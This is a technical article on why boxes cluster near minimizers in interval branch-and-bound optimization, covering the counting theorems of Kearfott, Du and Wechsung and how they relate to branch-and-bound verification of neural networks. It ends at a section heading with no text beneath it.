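# The cluster effect in interval branch-and-bound, near global minimizers and near decision boundaries

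## What is interval branch-and-bound, and what is a cluster of boxes?

Interval branch-and-bound finds the lowest value of a function over a region and guarantees that no lower value exists there. It cuts the region into ever smaller pieces and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the function over each piece. If that bound is higher than a function value already found elsewhere, the piece cannot contain the minimum, so the method discards it. Methods that follow the slope downhill are usually much faster, but they can settle in a valley that is not the deepest, and their results don't show when this has happened.

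The idea is about as old as interval arithmetic on computers. Madsen and Skelboe, in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization*, trace it to Ramon Moore's 1962 Stanford technical report and his 1966 book. The earliest uses they have seen of the phrase "global optimization" date from 1979.

Each piece is a box, which is a product of n intervals, one for each variable. It is an interval when n = 1 and a rectangle when n = 2. Its width w is the length of its longest side. Far from a minimizer (a point where the function takes its lowest value), the function is high and the method discards boxes quickly. Close to a minimizer, the function is barely above its minimum and the computed bounds are often too loose to show that it is above it at all, so small boxes pile up that the method can neither discard nor use. Kearfott and Du named this the cluster problem in their 1993 paper, *The Cluster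 Problem in Global Optimization*. Morgan and Shapiro had discussed clustering in 1987 for systems of second-degree equations, but Kearfott and Du attribute that case to a different cause.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic works on intervals in place of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. Each single operation is exact, meaning that it gives precisely the set of values the operation can produce from numbers in the two intervals. Kearfott explains in *Interval Computations* that a computer program rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the computed interval still contains all of these values despite rounding error, and the output can serve as a proof.

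The exactness disappears when operations are combined. Kearfott's example is x(x − 1) for x in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], while the true range is only [−1/4, 0]. To reach −1, the first x would have to equal 1 and the second 0 at the same time. The product rule uses only the two intervals, so it doesn't account for both coming from the same x.

The trouble therefore comes from repeated variables. Moore proved that the computed interval is the exact range of a rational expression if no division by zero occurs and each variable appears at most once, as Walster restates the theorem in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*. The way a formula is written therefore matters. *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* compares two forms of one function on [1, 2]. Written as (x − 1)², it gives the exact range, [0, 1].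 Multiplied out as x² − 2x + 1, it gives [1, 4] − [2, 4] + 1 = [−2, 3]. (The paper gives the lower end as −1, a subtraction error.) A quadratic is easy to rewrite so that its variable appears only once, but this is usually impossible for a function of many variables in which each variable is used in many intermediate quantities.

An inclusion function is a rule that gives, for each box, an interval guaranteed to contain every value the function takes there. Evaluating a formula in interval arithmetic is the simplest such rule, but others are tighter. Two numbers, the convergence order β and the prefactor K, describe how good a rule is on small boxes. On a box of width w, the rule's lower bound is at most K·w^β below the function's true minimum there. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) uses essentially this definition. The older definition, in Du and Kearfott's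 *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, calls the order α and measures how much wider the computed interval is than the true range. Wechsung and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for counting boxes, though the value of K can change.

The quadratic shows what the numbers mean. Take x² − 2x + 1, evaluated as written, on boxes inside [0, 2]. A short calculation puts the lower bound at most 2w too low, and exactly 2w too low on every box to the right of x = 1. So β = 1 and K = 2. (The computed interval is up to 4w too wide, so the older definition gives the same order with K = 4.)

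A common alternative, the mean-value form, takes the function's value at the centre c of the box and adds the product of two intervals, one bounding the derivative over the box and the other containing the offsets from c. For the same quadratic, the lower bound is at most ¾w² too low, so β = 2 and K = ¾. At w = 0.1 the error is at most 0.0075, compared with 0.2 for the previous method. At w = 0.01 it is at most 0.000075, compared with 0.02.

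### The search, step by step

The obvious way to use such bounds is to cut every side of the region into N equal parts and evaluate all the resulting boxes. Madsen and Skelboe note that this takes Nⁿ evaluations and that, with plain interval arithmetic, the error falls only in proportion to 1/N, so halving the error multiplies the work by 2ⁿ. In 1974 Skelboe proposed refining only the boxes that could still affect the answer, which is the core of branch-and-bound. Du and Kearfott analyse a version that works roughly as follows.

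1. Put the starting box on a list with its lower bound. Evaluate the function at the midpoint of the box and keep the result as the best value found so far.
2. Take a box from the list and cut it in half across its longest side.
3. Apply the inclusion function to both halves and enter them on the list with their lower bounds.
4. Discard every box on the list whose lower bound is higher than the best value. This is the midpoint test.
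5. Stop if the remaining boxes meet the stopping rule. Otherwise evaluate the function at the midpoint of the next box, update the best value if the new one is lower, and return to step 2.

The midpoint test is named for its sample points, which are usually midpoints. Kearfott (1998) notes in *Interval Analysis* that some programs instead run a local optimizer to get the best value as low as possible. Stopping rules also differ. Du and Kearfott stop when every box is narrower than a set width. Wechsung and colleagues stop when the best value and the smallest lower bound on the list differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The minimum lies between these two values.

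Step 4 never discards a box that contains a global minimizer, however loose the bounds are. The lower bound on such a box is at most the minimum, and the best value is at least the minimum, so the lower bound cannot exceed the best value. Loose bounds can only make the algorithm keep boxes that it should have discarded.

### A box that survives

Kearfott and Du illustrate this with f(x) = (x − 1)² on [0, 2], expanded as x² − 2x + 1. Its minimum is 0, at x = 1. This is the midpoint of the first box, so the search finds the exact minimum with its first evaluation. Even so, with the interval split into eight boxes of width ¼, the midpoint test removes only three. Five remain, although only the two that meet at x = 1 contain the minimizer.

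One of these needless boxes can stand for the rest. Suppose all boxes have width w and the minimizer lies on the border between two of them. The next box to the right is [1 + w, 1 + 2w]. On it the function runs from w² to 4w², so every value is above the minimum and the box ought to go. Interval arithmetic proceeds like this:

- X² = [1 + 2w + w², 1 + 4w + 4w²]
- 2X = [2 + 2w, 2 + 4w]
- X² − 2X + 1 = [−2w + w², 2w + 4w²]

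The lower end, −2w + w², is negative for every w below 2. Since f is never negative, the best value can never drop below the lower end, so the test never discards the box. (The preprint mistakenly gives the upper end as 2w + w², but this doesn't affect the midpoint test, which uses only the lower end.)

Cutting further does not help. At w = 0.1 the box is [1.1, 1.2], with a true minimum of 0.01 and a computed lower bound of −0.19. At w = 0.001 the true minimum is 0.000001 and the bound is −0.001999. The error has shrunk by a factor of 100, in proportion to the width, but the function's height above its global minimum has shrunk by a factor of 10,000, because a smooth function is flat at its lowest point. The error has therefore grown from 20 times that height to 2,000 times.

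The cluster is the set of boxes that survive in this way around a minimizer without containing it. Their number depends on how fast the error falls compared with the function. In several dimensions, they surround the minimizer, and Kearfott warned in 1998 that programs that use only bisection and the midpoint test are of limited use there, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with n. Du and Kearfott stress that the effect is local, occurring only near a minimizer, but the efficiency of the whole search depends on what happens there.

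### Verifying a neural network is the same kind of search

Neural-network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on all of the infinitely many inputs in some region. The standard example is robustness, which means that a correctly classified input keeps its label however its coordinates change, as long as each changes by at most r. The allowed inputs form a box of width 2r.

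Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) turned this into a minimization problem in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They build a function from the network's outputs, the margin function, that is positive where the property holds and negative where it fails. For robustness against one rival class, it is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The minimum of the margin function over the region is the margin, μ. A positive μ proves the property, and a point where the margin function is negative is a counterexample. The decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, is the set of inputs at which the function is zero.

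Only the sign of μ matters, which simplifies the search. Bunel and colleagues set the best value to 0 at the start, so the method discards a box once its lower bound is above 0 and stops as soon as it finds a negative value.

Their appendix contains a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs and two ReLU units. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first unit computes a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), the second computes b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the task is to show that −a − b > −5 when both inputs lie in [−2, 2]. This can be read as a robustness question in which class A has the constant score 5 and class B has the score a + b. The input (0, 0) then belongs to class A, and the task is to show that changing each coordinate by up to 2 does not alter the label. The margin function is 5 − a − b = 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. Its minimum over the square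 is μ = 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The decision boundary consists of the lines x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ + x₂ = −5, which pass just outside those corners.

Interval arithmetic on the whole square puts a and b each in [0, 4], so the lower bound on the margin function is 5 − 8 = −3, which is inconclusive. The bound is loose because of a repeated variable again, since a and b could both equal 4 only if x₁ + x₂ were 4 and −4 at once. The search has to branch, and there are two usual ways to do it.

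Input splitting cuts the input region into smaller boxes, as the interval method does. Bunel and colleagues halve the longest side, as Du and Kearfott do. In the example, one cut across x₁ raises the lower bound to −1 on both halves. Cutting each half across x₂ gives four squares, each with a lower bound of 1, which proves the property.

Activation splitting branches on whether a ReLU unit is on (passing its input) or off (giving zero). The first unit is unstable on the full square, meaning that the bounds allow either state. If it is off, a = 0 and the margin function is at least 5 − 4 = 1. If it is on, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so b = 0 and the margin function is again at least 1. Two subproblems are enough, provided the bounding method uses the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when bounding the second unit. Interval arithmetic on the square alone would not use it.

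Activation splitting can go no further once every unit is fixed as on or off. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the network then reduces to a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and the remaining check is easy. However, a network with N units can have up to 2^N on/off patterns, so a verifier depends on bounds that settle most of them without checking each one.

A complete verifier is one that, given enough time, returns either a proof or a counterexample. The word has a similar sense in optimization, where Neumaier (2004), in *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction*, applies it to techniques that provably find all solutions. Branch-and-bound remains the basis of the strongest complete verifiers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes them as running many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors, with bounds from β-CROWN,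 a method that encloses the network between linear functions and takes account of the units already fixed. (The β in that name has nothing to do with convergence order.)

Bunel and colleagues found that properties with a small margin are much harder to prove or disprove than those with a large one. Near a decision boundary, an input-splitting verifier has little room for error in showing that its lower bounds are above zero. The midpoint test has a similar difficulty near a minimizer. Does the clustering of boxes that Kearfott and Du described also explain why verifiers stall on such inputs, and what would eliminate it?

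## How many boxes pile up around a smooth minimizer?

Kearfott and Du used the comparison between a bound's error and the function's height above its minimum to count the surviving boxes for functions of one variable. In 1994, Du and Kearfott extended the count to several variables. Both papers deal mainly with a smooth minimizer inside the search region, where the slope is zero and the function curves upwards in every direction.

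### The count in one variable

Suppose all boxes near the minimizer x* have width w, x* lies on the border between two of them, and the search has already found the minimum value f(x*). If we number the boxes to the right of x* as 0, 1, 2, and so on, moving away from x*, then box j begins at distance jw from x*.

Since the slope at x* is zero, Taylor's theorem puts the function's height above the minimum at distance d at ½f″(ξ)d², where ξ is some point between x* and the point in question. Let λ₁ be the smallest value of the second derivative in the area that the cluster occupies, and assume that it is positive. Every point of box j is at least jw away from x*, so the function there is at least ½λ₁(jw)² above its minimum. The inclusion function's lower bound is at most Kw^β below the true minimum on the box. The midpoint test therefore discards box j whenever

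½λ₁(jw)² > Kw^β, or equivalently j > √(2K/λ₁) · w^((β−2)/2).

Let J be the right-hand side of the second inequality, rounded down to a whole number. Only boxes 0 to J can survive on the right of x*, which is J + 1 boxes. The same argument applies on the left, so at most 2J + 2 boxes remain, including the two that touch the minimizer.

The cluster extends about √(2K/λ₁) · w^(β/2) from the minimizer. This distance shrinks as the boxes get smaller, but with first-order bounds it shrinks only like √w, so more and more boxes fit inside it.

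The exponent (β − 2)/2 determines how the number of boxes can change as their width w shrinks. If β is below 2, the number may grow without limit. For β = 1 it grows like 1/√w, so making the boxes 100 times narrower can put ten times as many in the cluster. If β = 2, the number stays below a constant that depends on K/λ₁, whatever the width. If β is above 2, J falls to zero once the boxes are small enough, and only the two boxes that touch the minimizer remain.

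### Counting the 1993 example by hand

Kearfott and Du tested this on (x − 1)², evaluated as x(x − 2) + 1. The example is simple enough to count exactly. On the box X = [1 + jw, 1 + (j + 1)w], interval arithmetic gives:

- X − 2 = [−1 + jw, −1 + (j + 1)w]
- lower end of X(X − 2) = (1 + (j + 1)w)(−1 + jw) = −1 − w + j(j + 1)w²
- lower end of X(X − 2) + 1 = j(j + 1)w² − w

When the search starts from [0, 2], the best value is 0 immediately, so the box survives exactly when j(j + 1)w² ≤ w, or j(j + 1) ≤ 1/w. The same condition holds for the boxes to the left of x = 1.

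The program kept halving the interval until the width fell below a set limit, so w is always 2 divided by a power of two. For a limit of 0.01, the final width is 2/256 = 1/128. The largest j that satisfies the condition is 10, since 10 × 11 = 110 and 11 × 12 = 132. Boxes 0 to 10 survive on each side, for a total of 22, which matches the program's count. The same calculation also gives the other five counts in the published row exactly.

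| Limit on width | Final width w | Largest surviving j | Boxes left, by hand and in the experiment | Most that the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1/128 | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| 10⁻³ | 1/1,024 | 31 | 64 | 66 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1/16,384 | 127 | 256 | 258 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1/131,072 | 361 | 724 | 726 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1/1,048,576 | 1,023 | 2,048 | 2,050 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1/16,777,216 | 4,095 | 8,192 | 8,194 |

The last column uses λ₁ = 2 and K = 1, since the lower bound on box j is too low by w − jw². The theorem is off by only two boxes in every row. The older, width-based definition gives K = 2, which raises the limit at w = 1/1,024 from 66 to 92, so it suits the midpoint test less well.

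The choice of formula makes a difference of similar size. Writing the same function as x² − 2x + 1 would leave 91 boxes at w = 1/1,024 instead of 64.

From the starting interval [0.101, 5], repeated halving never puts a border at x = 1. The counts for the same six limits were 20, 82, 231, 655, 2,617 and 7,402. They grow unevenly because the final width doesn't fall by exactly a factor of ten each time (it falls by a factor of 16 between the first two). The simple estimate 2/√w accounts for this and matches every count except the fourth, where it gives 654. Kearfott and Du also ran a series in which each limit was a quarter of the one before, for which the theory predicts that the count doubles each time. From [0, 2] the program left 64, 128, 256 and 512 boxes, and from [0.101, 5] it left 82, 164, 327 and 655.

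For the second-order forms, the number of boxes left did not change with the width. One of these, a Taylor form, adds the function's value at the centre c, its slope at c times (X − c), and half its second derivative at c times (X − c)². Starting from [0, 2], the Taylor form left two boxes and the mean-value form left six, whereas the first-order form had gone from 22 boxes to 8,192 over the same range of widths.

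Calculating by hand gives the two boxes but not the six. On box j, the Taylor form has the lower bound (j² − ¼)w², and the mean-value form has (j² − ¾)w² if the derivative is evaluated as 2X − 2. Both bounds are positive for j ≥ 1, so each form should leave only the two boxes that touch the minimizer. The paper doesn't give the formula used for the derivative, so the source of the other four boxes is unclear. Kearfott and Du suggest that the Taylor form might have an order above 2 for this function. The lower bound shows that the order is exactly 2, but K is only ¼. Judging by the counts, the labels on the last two rows of both tables appear to have been swapped. If so, the Taylor form seems to have left two or three boxes from [0.101, 5], and the mean-value form five or six.

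The other test function, x² − sin x, has its minimizer at about 0.45018. Starting from [0.45, 5], first-order bounds left 7, 27, 76, 228, 1,165 and 4,671 boxes, and the mean-value form left four to six. The first-order counts eventually grow a little faster than 1/√w. The minimizer is only 0.00018 from the left end of the interval, so few boxes can cluster on that side until they are very narrow.

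Second-order bounds take more computation on each box. Kearfott (1997), in *Empirical Evaluation of Innovations in Interval Branch and Bound Algorithms*, limits this extra work in a program for solving equations by trying the plain interval formula first and computing a second-order bound only on boxes that the formula fails to exclude.

### Several variables

In n variables the curvature depends on the direction. The second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, and its smallest eigenvalue λ₁ is the curvature in the flattest direction. As before, the theorem uses the smallest value of λ₁ in the cluster. This value approaches λ₁ at the minimizer as the cluster shrinks.

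Du and Kearfott reduce the problem to one variable by sorting the boxes into rings. Ring j contains the boxes that are j steps from the minimizer, counting along whichever axis they are furthest away. In two dimensions each ring beyond the first is a hollow square, and in three it is a hollow cube. Every point in ring j is at least jw from the minimizer, so the function there is at least ½λ₁(jw)² above its minimum. This is the inequality from the one-variable case, and it leads to the same J. If the minimizer is a corner shared by several boxes, rings 0 to J together form a cube that is 2J + 2 boxes long on each side. The number of boxes left is therefore at most

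(2⌊√(2K/λ₁) · w^((β−2)/2)⌋ + 2)ⁿ,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The published formula has + 1 in place of + 2, but this must be a slip. When J = 0 it would allow only one box, although 2ⁿ boxes meet at the minimizer and the test can never discard any of them. The proof supports + 2, as does the 1993 theorem. The difference has no effect on how fast the count grows.

With first-order bounds, the limit grows like w^(−n/2). If 2K/λ₁ = 1 and w = 0.0001, the limit is 202 boxes in one dimension, 40,804 in two and about 8.2 million in three. With second-order bounds and the same constants, the limit is 4ⁿ boxes at any width, which is 64 in three dimensions. It still exceeds a million in ten dimensions, unless K is small enough compared with λ₁ to make J zero.

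Du and Kearfott ran two experiments in the plane, both on the region [−10, 20] × [−3, 10]. The first function is (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)². The second is the six-hump camel function, 4x₁² − 2.1x₁⁴ + ⅓x₁⁶ + x₁x₂ − 4x₂² + 4x₂⁴. It is a harder problem, with two global minimizers and 15 stationary points in the region. They used the mean-value form to compute the second-order bounds.

| Limit on width | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/40 | 1/80 | 1/160 |
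|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, first order | 119 | 236 | 467 | 927 | 1,057 |
| Sum of squares, second order | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Six-hump camel, first order | 105 | 149 | 291 | 571 | 1,140 |
| Six-hump camel, second order | 35 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

For n = 2 and β = 1, the theory predicts that the count doubles whenever the width halves. The camel function fits this from the second column onwards, and its second-order counts stay between 23 and 35 for the two minimizers together. Although the theory describes only the neighbourhood of a minimizer, it fits here because the function is high around its many hills and saddles, so the midpoint test eliminates those regions early.

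The count for the sum of squares also doubles until the last column, which should probably read about 1,850. With the first-order formula, boxes with sides w₁ and w₂ survive if they lie within about √(w₁ + w₂) of the minimizer, so their number is roughly the area of that disc divided by the area of one box, which is π(1/w₁ + 1/w₂). For the widths that halving produces in this region, the estimate is 115, 231, 462, 924 and 1,848. The first four are within 4 per cent of the published counts, so the 1,057 in the last column looks like a misprint. The paper's interval formula for this example, X₁(X₁ − 2) + X₂(X₂ − 2) + 2, is also wrong, because it belongs to (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², not to the function the paper names. The two functions differ only in the position of the minimizer, so the clusters should be nearly the same size.

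### Why the formula gives only an upper limit

Du and Kearfott write that there "may" be a severe cluster when β is below 2. The order β and the prefactor K describe the largest error a rule can make, and its actual error may be much smaller. If the bounds are exact, no cluster forms. For example, evaluating (x − 1)² as written, with x appearing only once, gives exact bounds and leaves only the two boxes that touch x = 1.

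The theorem also inflates the limit by counting a whole ring if any box in it might survive, so the counted boxes fill a square even though the true cluster is round. For the sum of squares on square boxes with first-order bounds, it allows about 8/w boxes, while the disc contains about 6.3/w. The gap widens when the curvature is uneven. If the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 200, the cluster is an ellipse ten times longer than it is wide, but the theorem uses the smaller eigenvalue in both directions. Wechsung and colleagues recount that Neumaier later estimated the count from the volume of the ellipsoid, which depends on the determinant of the Hessian instead of λ₁.

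Assuming a perfectly even mesh does little harm, even though real searches don't produce one. Where one box is wider than its neighbour, cutting it to match can only add boxes to the count. The 1993 program ended with only one or two box sizes around each minimizer. A bigger simplification is that both papers leave out the acceleration devices of practical programs, such as interval Newton methods, so their counts describe the midpoint test alone.

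The assumption that the search has already found the exact minimum matters more than it may seem. Du and Kearfott drop it in a second theorem, where the minimizer may lie anywhere inside a box and the best value comes from the nearest corner. That corner is at most w/2 away along each axis, so the best value is at most (n/8)λₙw² above the minimum, where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the cluster. The test has that much less room, and it is now certain to discard ring j only if

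j² > (2K/λ₁) · w^(β−2) + (n/4)(λₙ/λ₁).

(The published total built on this inequality omits a factor of 2, so it counts only one side of the minimizer in each direction.) The new term doesn't depend on w, so first-order bounds still give the same rate of growth. It also doesn't depend on K or β, so better bounds can't remove it. With ten variables and a largest eigenvalue 100 times the smallest, the term equals 250. Under the formula, boxes up to 15 steps away can then survive even if every bound is exact. The conclusion that orders above 2 leave no cluster therefore relies on a good objective value found so far as well as on good bounds. This is a reason to run a local optimizer early in the search.

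### Clusters with a different cause

The clusters that Morgan and Shapiro described in 1987 arose in a method for finding all solutions of a system of equations. The method discards a box if one of the equations can't hold anywhere in it, and otherwise cuts the box further. *Some Tests of Generalized Bisection* (Kearfott, 1987) reports results for this method on pairs of straight lines that cross. The method ended with 6 boxes around the crossing point when the angle between the lines was 30°, 14 at 10°, 118 at 1°, and 6,900 at one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree).

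The cluster forms because the method checks the equations one at a time, so a box survives if both lines pass through it, even at different points. Loose bounds don't contribute, since each variable appears only once in each equation and interval arithmetic therefore gives the exact range. When the lines are nearly parallel, many boxes survive. A hand count for angle θ gives 2⌊1/tan θ⌋ + 4 boxes, which is 6, 14 and 118 for the first three angles and 6,878 for the last. This formula doesn't depend on the width of the boxes, so their number stays the same as the search continues.

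Loose bounds can also cause clusters when a program solves equations, but the order of bounds needed to limit them is lower. Schichl and Neumaier (2004), in *Exclusion Regions for Systems of Equations*, find that with first-order bounds the number of boxes near a solution is roughly proportional to Cⁿ divided by the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives), where C measures the error of the bounds. The number can be large if the determinant is small, but it doesn't grow as the boxes shrink, because the values of the equations near an ordinary solution move away from zero in proportion to the distance. Near a smooth minimizer, the objective rises with the square of the distance.

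### Flat minimizers and higher orders

The count fails if the curvature at the minimizer is zero in some direction, because λ₁ is then zero and the formula divides by it. The same reasoning still works if the function rises like c·d^p at distance d, for some power p. The test discards box j once c(jw)^p exceeds Kw^β, so the number of boxes on each side is about

(K/c)^(1/p) · w^(β/p − 1).

The number of boxes stays bounded only if β is at least p. Kearfott and Du consider a zero second derivative with a positive third derivative, and find that a severe cluster is possible when β is below 3. But at an interior minimizer with a zero second derivative, the third derivative must also be zero, or the function would fall on one side. The function then rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance, so β must be at least 4 to keep the number of boxes bounded. Third-order bounds would still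 allow a cluster that grows like w^(−1/4), slowly but without limit as w shrinks.

Whether a flat minimizer produces a cluster depends on how the formula is written. For x⁴, the mean-value form leaves six boxes around x = 0 at every box width w, because the derivative 4x³ is so small there that the error also shrinks with w⁴. The function (x − 1)⁴ has the same shape, shifted by 1, but when it is multiplied out, the terms of its derivative are large and almost cancel near x = 1. Most of this cancellation is lost in interval arithmetic, so the error shrinks only with w² and the cluster grows like 1/√w, with close to 190 boxes on each side at w = 0.0001.

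Kearfott and Du note that in one variable, inclusion functions up to order 5 take little computation and even order 7 is not difficult. Higher orders are much harder to achieve in several variables. Kumar and Bajaj (2026), in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, explain that a Taylor polynomial of degree q, combined with a bound on the remainder, gives an order of at least q + 1. But a program must then find the polynomial's minimum over the box, which is NP-hard in general, and bounding the polynomial with less computation can lose the extra order. For this reason, global solvers don't yet use such models. The usual alternative, a convex function that lies below the original one, can't exceed order 2 for general smooth functions.

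Kumar and Bajaj propose a third-order bound that avoids the hard minimization. They subtract a cubic term from the second-degree Taylor polynomial. Its coefficient is meant to be large enough that the lowest value always lies at a corner of the box, so that only the corners need checking. In tests on 130 problems, their program explored fewer boxes and took less time than two second-order methods. But their condition on the coefficient fails where a cluster would form. For x² on [−1, 1], expanded at 0, the condition permits x² − 0.1|x|³, which equals 0.9 at both ends and 0 in the middle. Checking only the ends would give a lower bound of 0.9 for a function whose minimum is 0. For a smooth minimizer in several variables, second-order bounds therefore remain the practical standard, and with them the size of the cluster depends on K and λ₁.

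## Are second-order bounds enough to prevent a cluster?

Second-order bounds keep the number of boxes around a smooth minimizer from growing as the search becomes more precise. That number can still range from one to many millions, depending on the prefactor K, the curvature λ₁, the dimension n and the position of the minimizer inside its box.

### Counting with volumes

Du and Kearfott count the boxes left by a search that stops at a chosen box width. To count them for a search that stops at a tolerance ε, which is a gap in function value, suppose that the search has already found the minimum and that the bounds are as loose as K and β allow. On a box of width w that contains the minimizer, the lower bound is then Kw^β below the minimum. The search cannot stop until this error is at most ε, so the width of that box must come down to

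δ = (ε/K)^(1/β).

The lower bound is also ε too low on all other boxes of width δ. The midpoint test therefore keeps the boxes that contain part of the near-optimal region, where the function is within ε of its global minimum, and discards the rest. The size of the cluster is the number of boxes of width δ needed to cover this region.

For small ε this region is very nearly the ellipsoid ½yᵀHy ≤ ε, where y is the offset from the minimizer and H is the Hessian there. Neumaier's 2004 survey estimates the number of boxes by dividing the volume of the ellipsoid by the volume of one box. Wechsung and colleagues write the estimate as

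N ≈ γₙ√((2ε)ⁿ/det H) ÷ (ε/K)^(n/β) = γₙ K^(n/β) √(2ⁿ/det H) · ε^(n(1/2 − 1/β)),

where γₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

The power of ε comes from dividing the width of the region, which is proportional to √ε, by the width of a box, which is proportional to ε^(1/β). The number of boxes that fit along each axis is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2 − 1/β). With first-order bounds, making the tolerance 100 times smaller multiplies the total count by 10 in one dimension, by 100 in two and by 10 billion in ten. With second-order bounds the power is zero, so the tolerance does not affect the count. With third-order bounds the count falls like ε^(n/6) until one box is enough. Wechsung and colleagues caution that the search as a whole may still take longer at a smaller tolerance, since N includes only the boxes that cover the near-optimal region, and that region shrinks with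 the tolerance.

Du and Kearfott's count grows like w^(n(β−2)/2), which looks different because their tolerance is a box width, w. Replacing w with δ gives ε^(n(β−2)/(2β)), or ε^(n(1/2 − 1/β)). The clusters are also the same size. Du and Kearfott's extends √(2K/λ₁) · w^(β/2) from the minimizer, and at w = δ this equals √(2ε/λ₁), the distance to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. With first-order bounds, δ is proportional to ε, so both formulas have the power −n/2. With third-order bounds, the power is n/2 for w and n/6 for ε, because making ε 1,000 times smaller makes δ only 10 times smaller.

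### Why volume misleads in high dimensions

The ratio of volumes is a valid lower limit on N, since the total volume of the boxes must be at least that of the region they cover. Wechsung and colleagues object that it is a poor estimate when n is large. The volume of the unit ball peaks at about 5.3 in five dimensions, falls to 2.55 in ten and 0.026 in twenty, and tends to zero as n grows. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the cluster problem disappears in high dimensions however large K is.

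The volume estimate can be far too low. With 40 variables, curvature λ₁ in every direction, and second-order bounds with K = λ₁, it gives 0.004 boxes. Yet the near-optimal region is a ball about 2.8 box widths across, so it extends through all 80 faces of a box centred on the minimizer. Covering it with a grid of such boxes takes at least 81.

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume also lies close to its surface. Lowering the height limit ε by 10 per cent removes 41 per cent of the near-optimal region's volume in 10 dimensions and 99.5 per cent in 100. The volume is spread out in so many directions that most of the boxes needed to cover the region contain very little of it.

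### Covering the region directly

Wechsung and colleagues instead place one box of width δ with the minimizer at its centre and work out which other boxes are needed to cover the region. They first enclose the ellipsoid in a ball of radius R = √(2ε/λ₁). For second-order bounds, δ = √(ε/K), so R/δ = √(2K/λ₁). The tolerance ε cancels, so the boxes needed depend only on K/λ₁ and n.

If δ is at least 2R, the central box contains the whole ball, so there is no cluster. This happens when K ≤ λ₁/8.

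For larger K, consider a point that lies outside the central box's range along m axes at once. It is more than δ/2 from the minimizer along each of these axes, so its distance from the minimizer is more than √m · δ/2. If K ≤ mλ₁/8, this distance is greater than R, so the ball contains no such point. The counts follow from this:

- If K ≤ λ₁/4, every point of the ball is outside the range along at most one axis. The central box and its 2n face-to-face neighbours cover the ball, which makes 1 + 2n boxes.
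- If K ≤ 3λ₁/8, a point can be outside along two axes. This adds 2n(n − 1) diagonal neighbours, for a total of 1 + 2n².
- If K ≤ λ₁/2, the total is 1 + 8n/3 − 2n² + 4n³/3. (The published table has −3n², which would give 18 boxes for n = 3, where the correct number is 3³ = 27.)

Each further step of λ₁/8 raises the power of n by one. Above 9λ₁/4, Wechsung and colleagues switch to a cruder limit, which grows exponentially with n:

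N ≤ cⁿ⁻¹(c + 2n⌈(√2 − 1)√(K/λ₁)⌉), with c = ⌈2√(K/λ₁)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

The sum of squares x₁² + … + xₙ² is a convenient example because λ₁ = 2 and the near-optimal region is exactly a ball of radius √ε, which is 0.01 for a tolerance of 0.0001. The table compares the volume estimate with the number of boxes needed from a grid that has the minimizer at the centre of one box.

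| K | K/λ₁ | Box width δ | Volume estimate, n = 2 | Boxes needed, n = 2 | Volume estimate, n = 10 | Boxes needed, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.0200 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0141 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.08 | 21 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 0.0115 | 2.4 | 9 | 0.6 | 201 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0100 | 3.1 | 9 | 2.6 | 1,161 |
| 5 | 5/2 | 0.0045 | 15.7 | 25 | 7,969 | 455,769 |

All five rows have second-order bounds and the same function and tolerance. Making K 20 times larger raises the count from 1 to 25 in two dimensions, which would hardly affect a solver, but from 1 to 455,769 in ten. Earlier analyses had stressed the order of the bounds, and Neumaier had concluded that second-order bounds could still leave a number of boxes exponential in n. Wechsung and colleagues showed that whether they do depends on K.

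The cluster changes less at K = 9λ₁/4 than the published limits suggest. In the last row, the published limit is 32 boxes in two dimensions and 6,291,456 in ten, well above the numbers needed. The limit also grows exponentially with n, but the cluster may not. By the argument above, a point of the ball can be outside the central box's range along fewer than 8K/λ₁ axes, so for a fixed K/λ₁ the count is eventually a polynomial in n. At K/λ₁ = 5/2, up to 19 axes can be involved, so the growth is as bad as exponential until n reaches about 20. For K between 5λ₁/4 and 9λ₁/4, the published formula is slightly too low because it omits boxes that are two steps out along one axis and one step out along another.

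Enclosing the ellipsoid in a ball can also inflate the count. Suppose K = 1/2 and the curvature is 2 along one of ten axes and 200 along the other nine. The formula allows 21 boxes, but the ellipsoid sticks out of the central box only along the flat axis, so three are enough.

The near-optimal region of most functions is only approximately an ellipsoid. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, allow for this by assuming the function rises at half the rate given by its curvature. The limit for a single box then becomes λ₁/16. The factor of two is a safety margin, and any factor above one would work if ε is small enough.

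### Where the minimizer lies in its box

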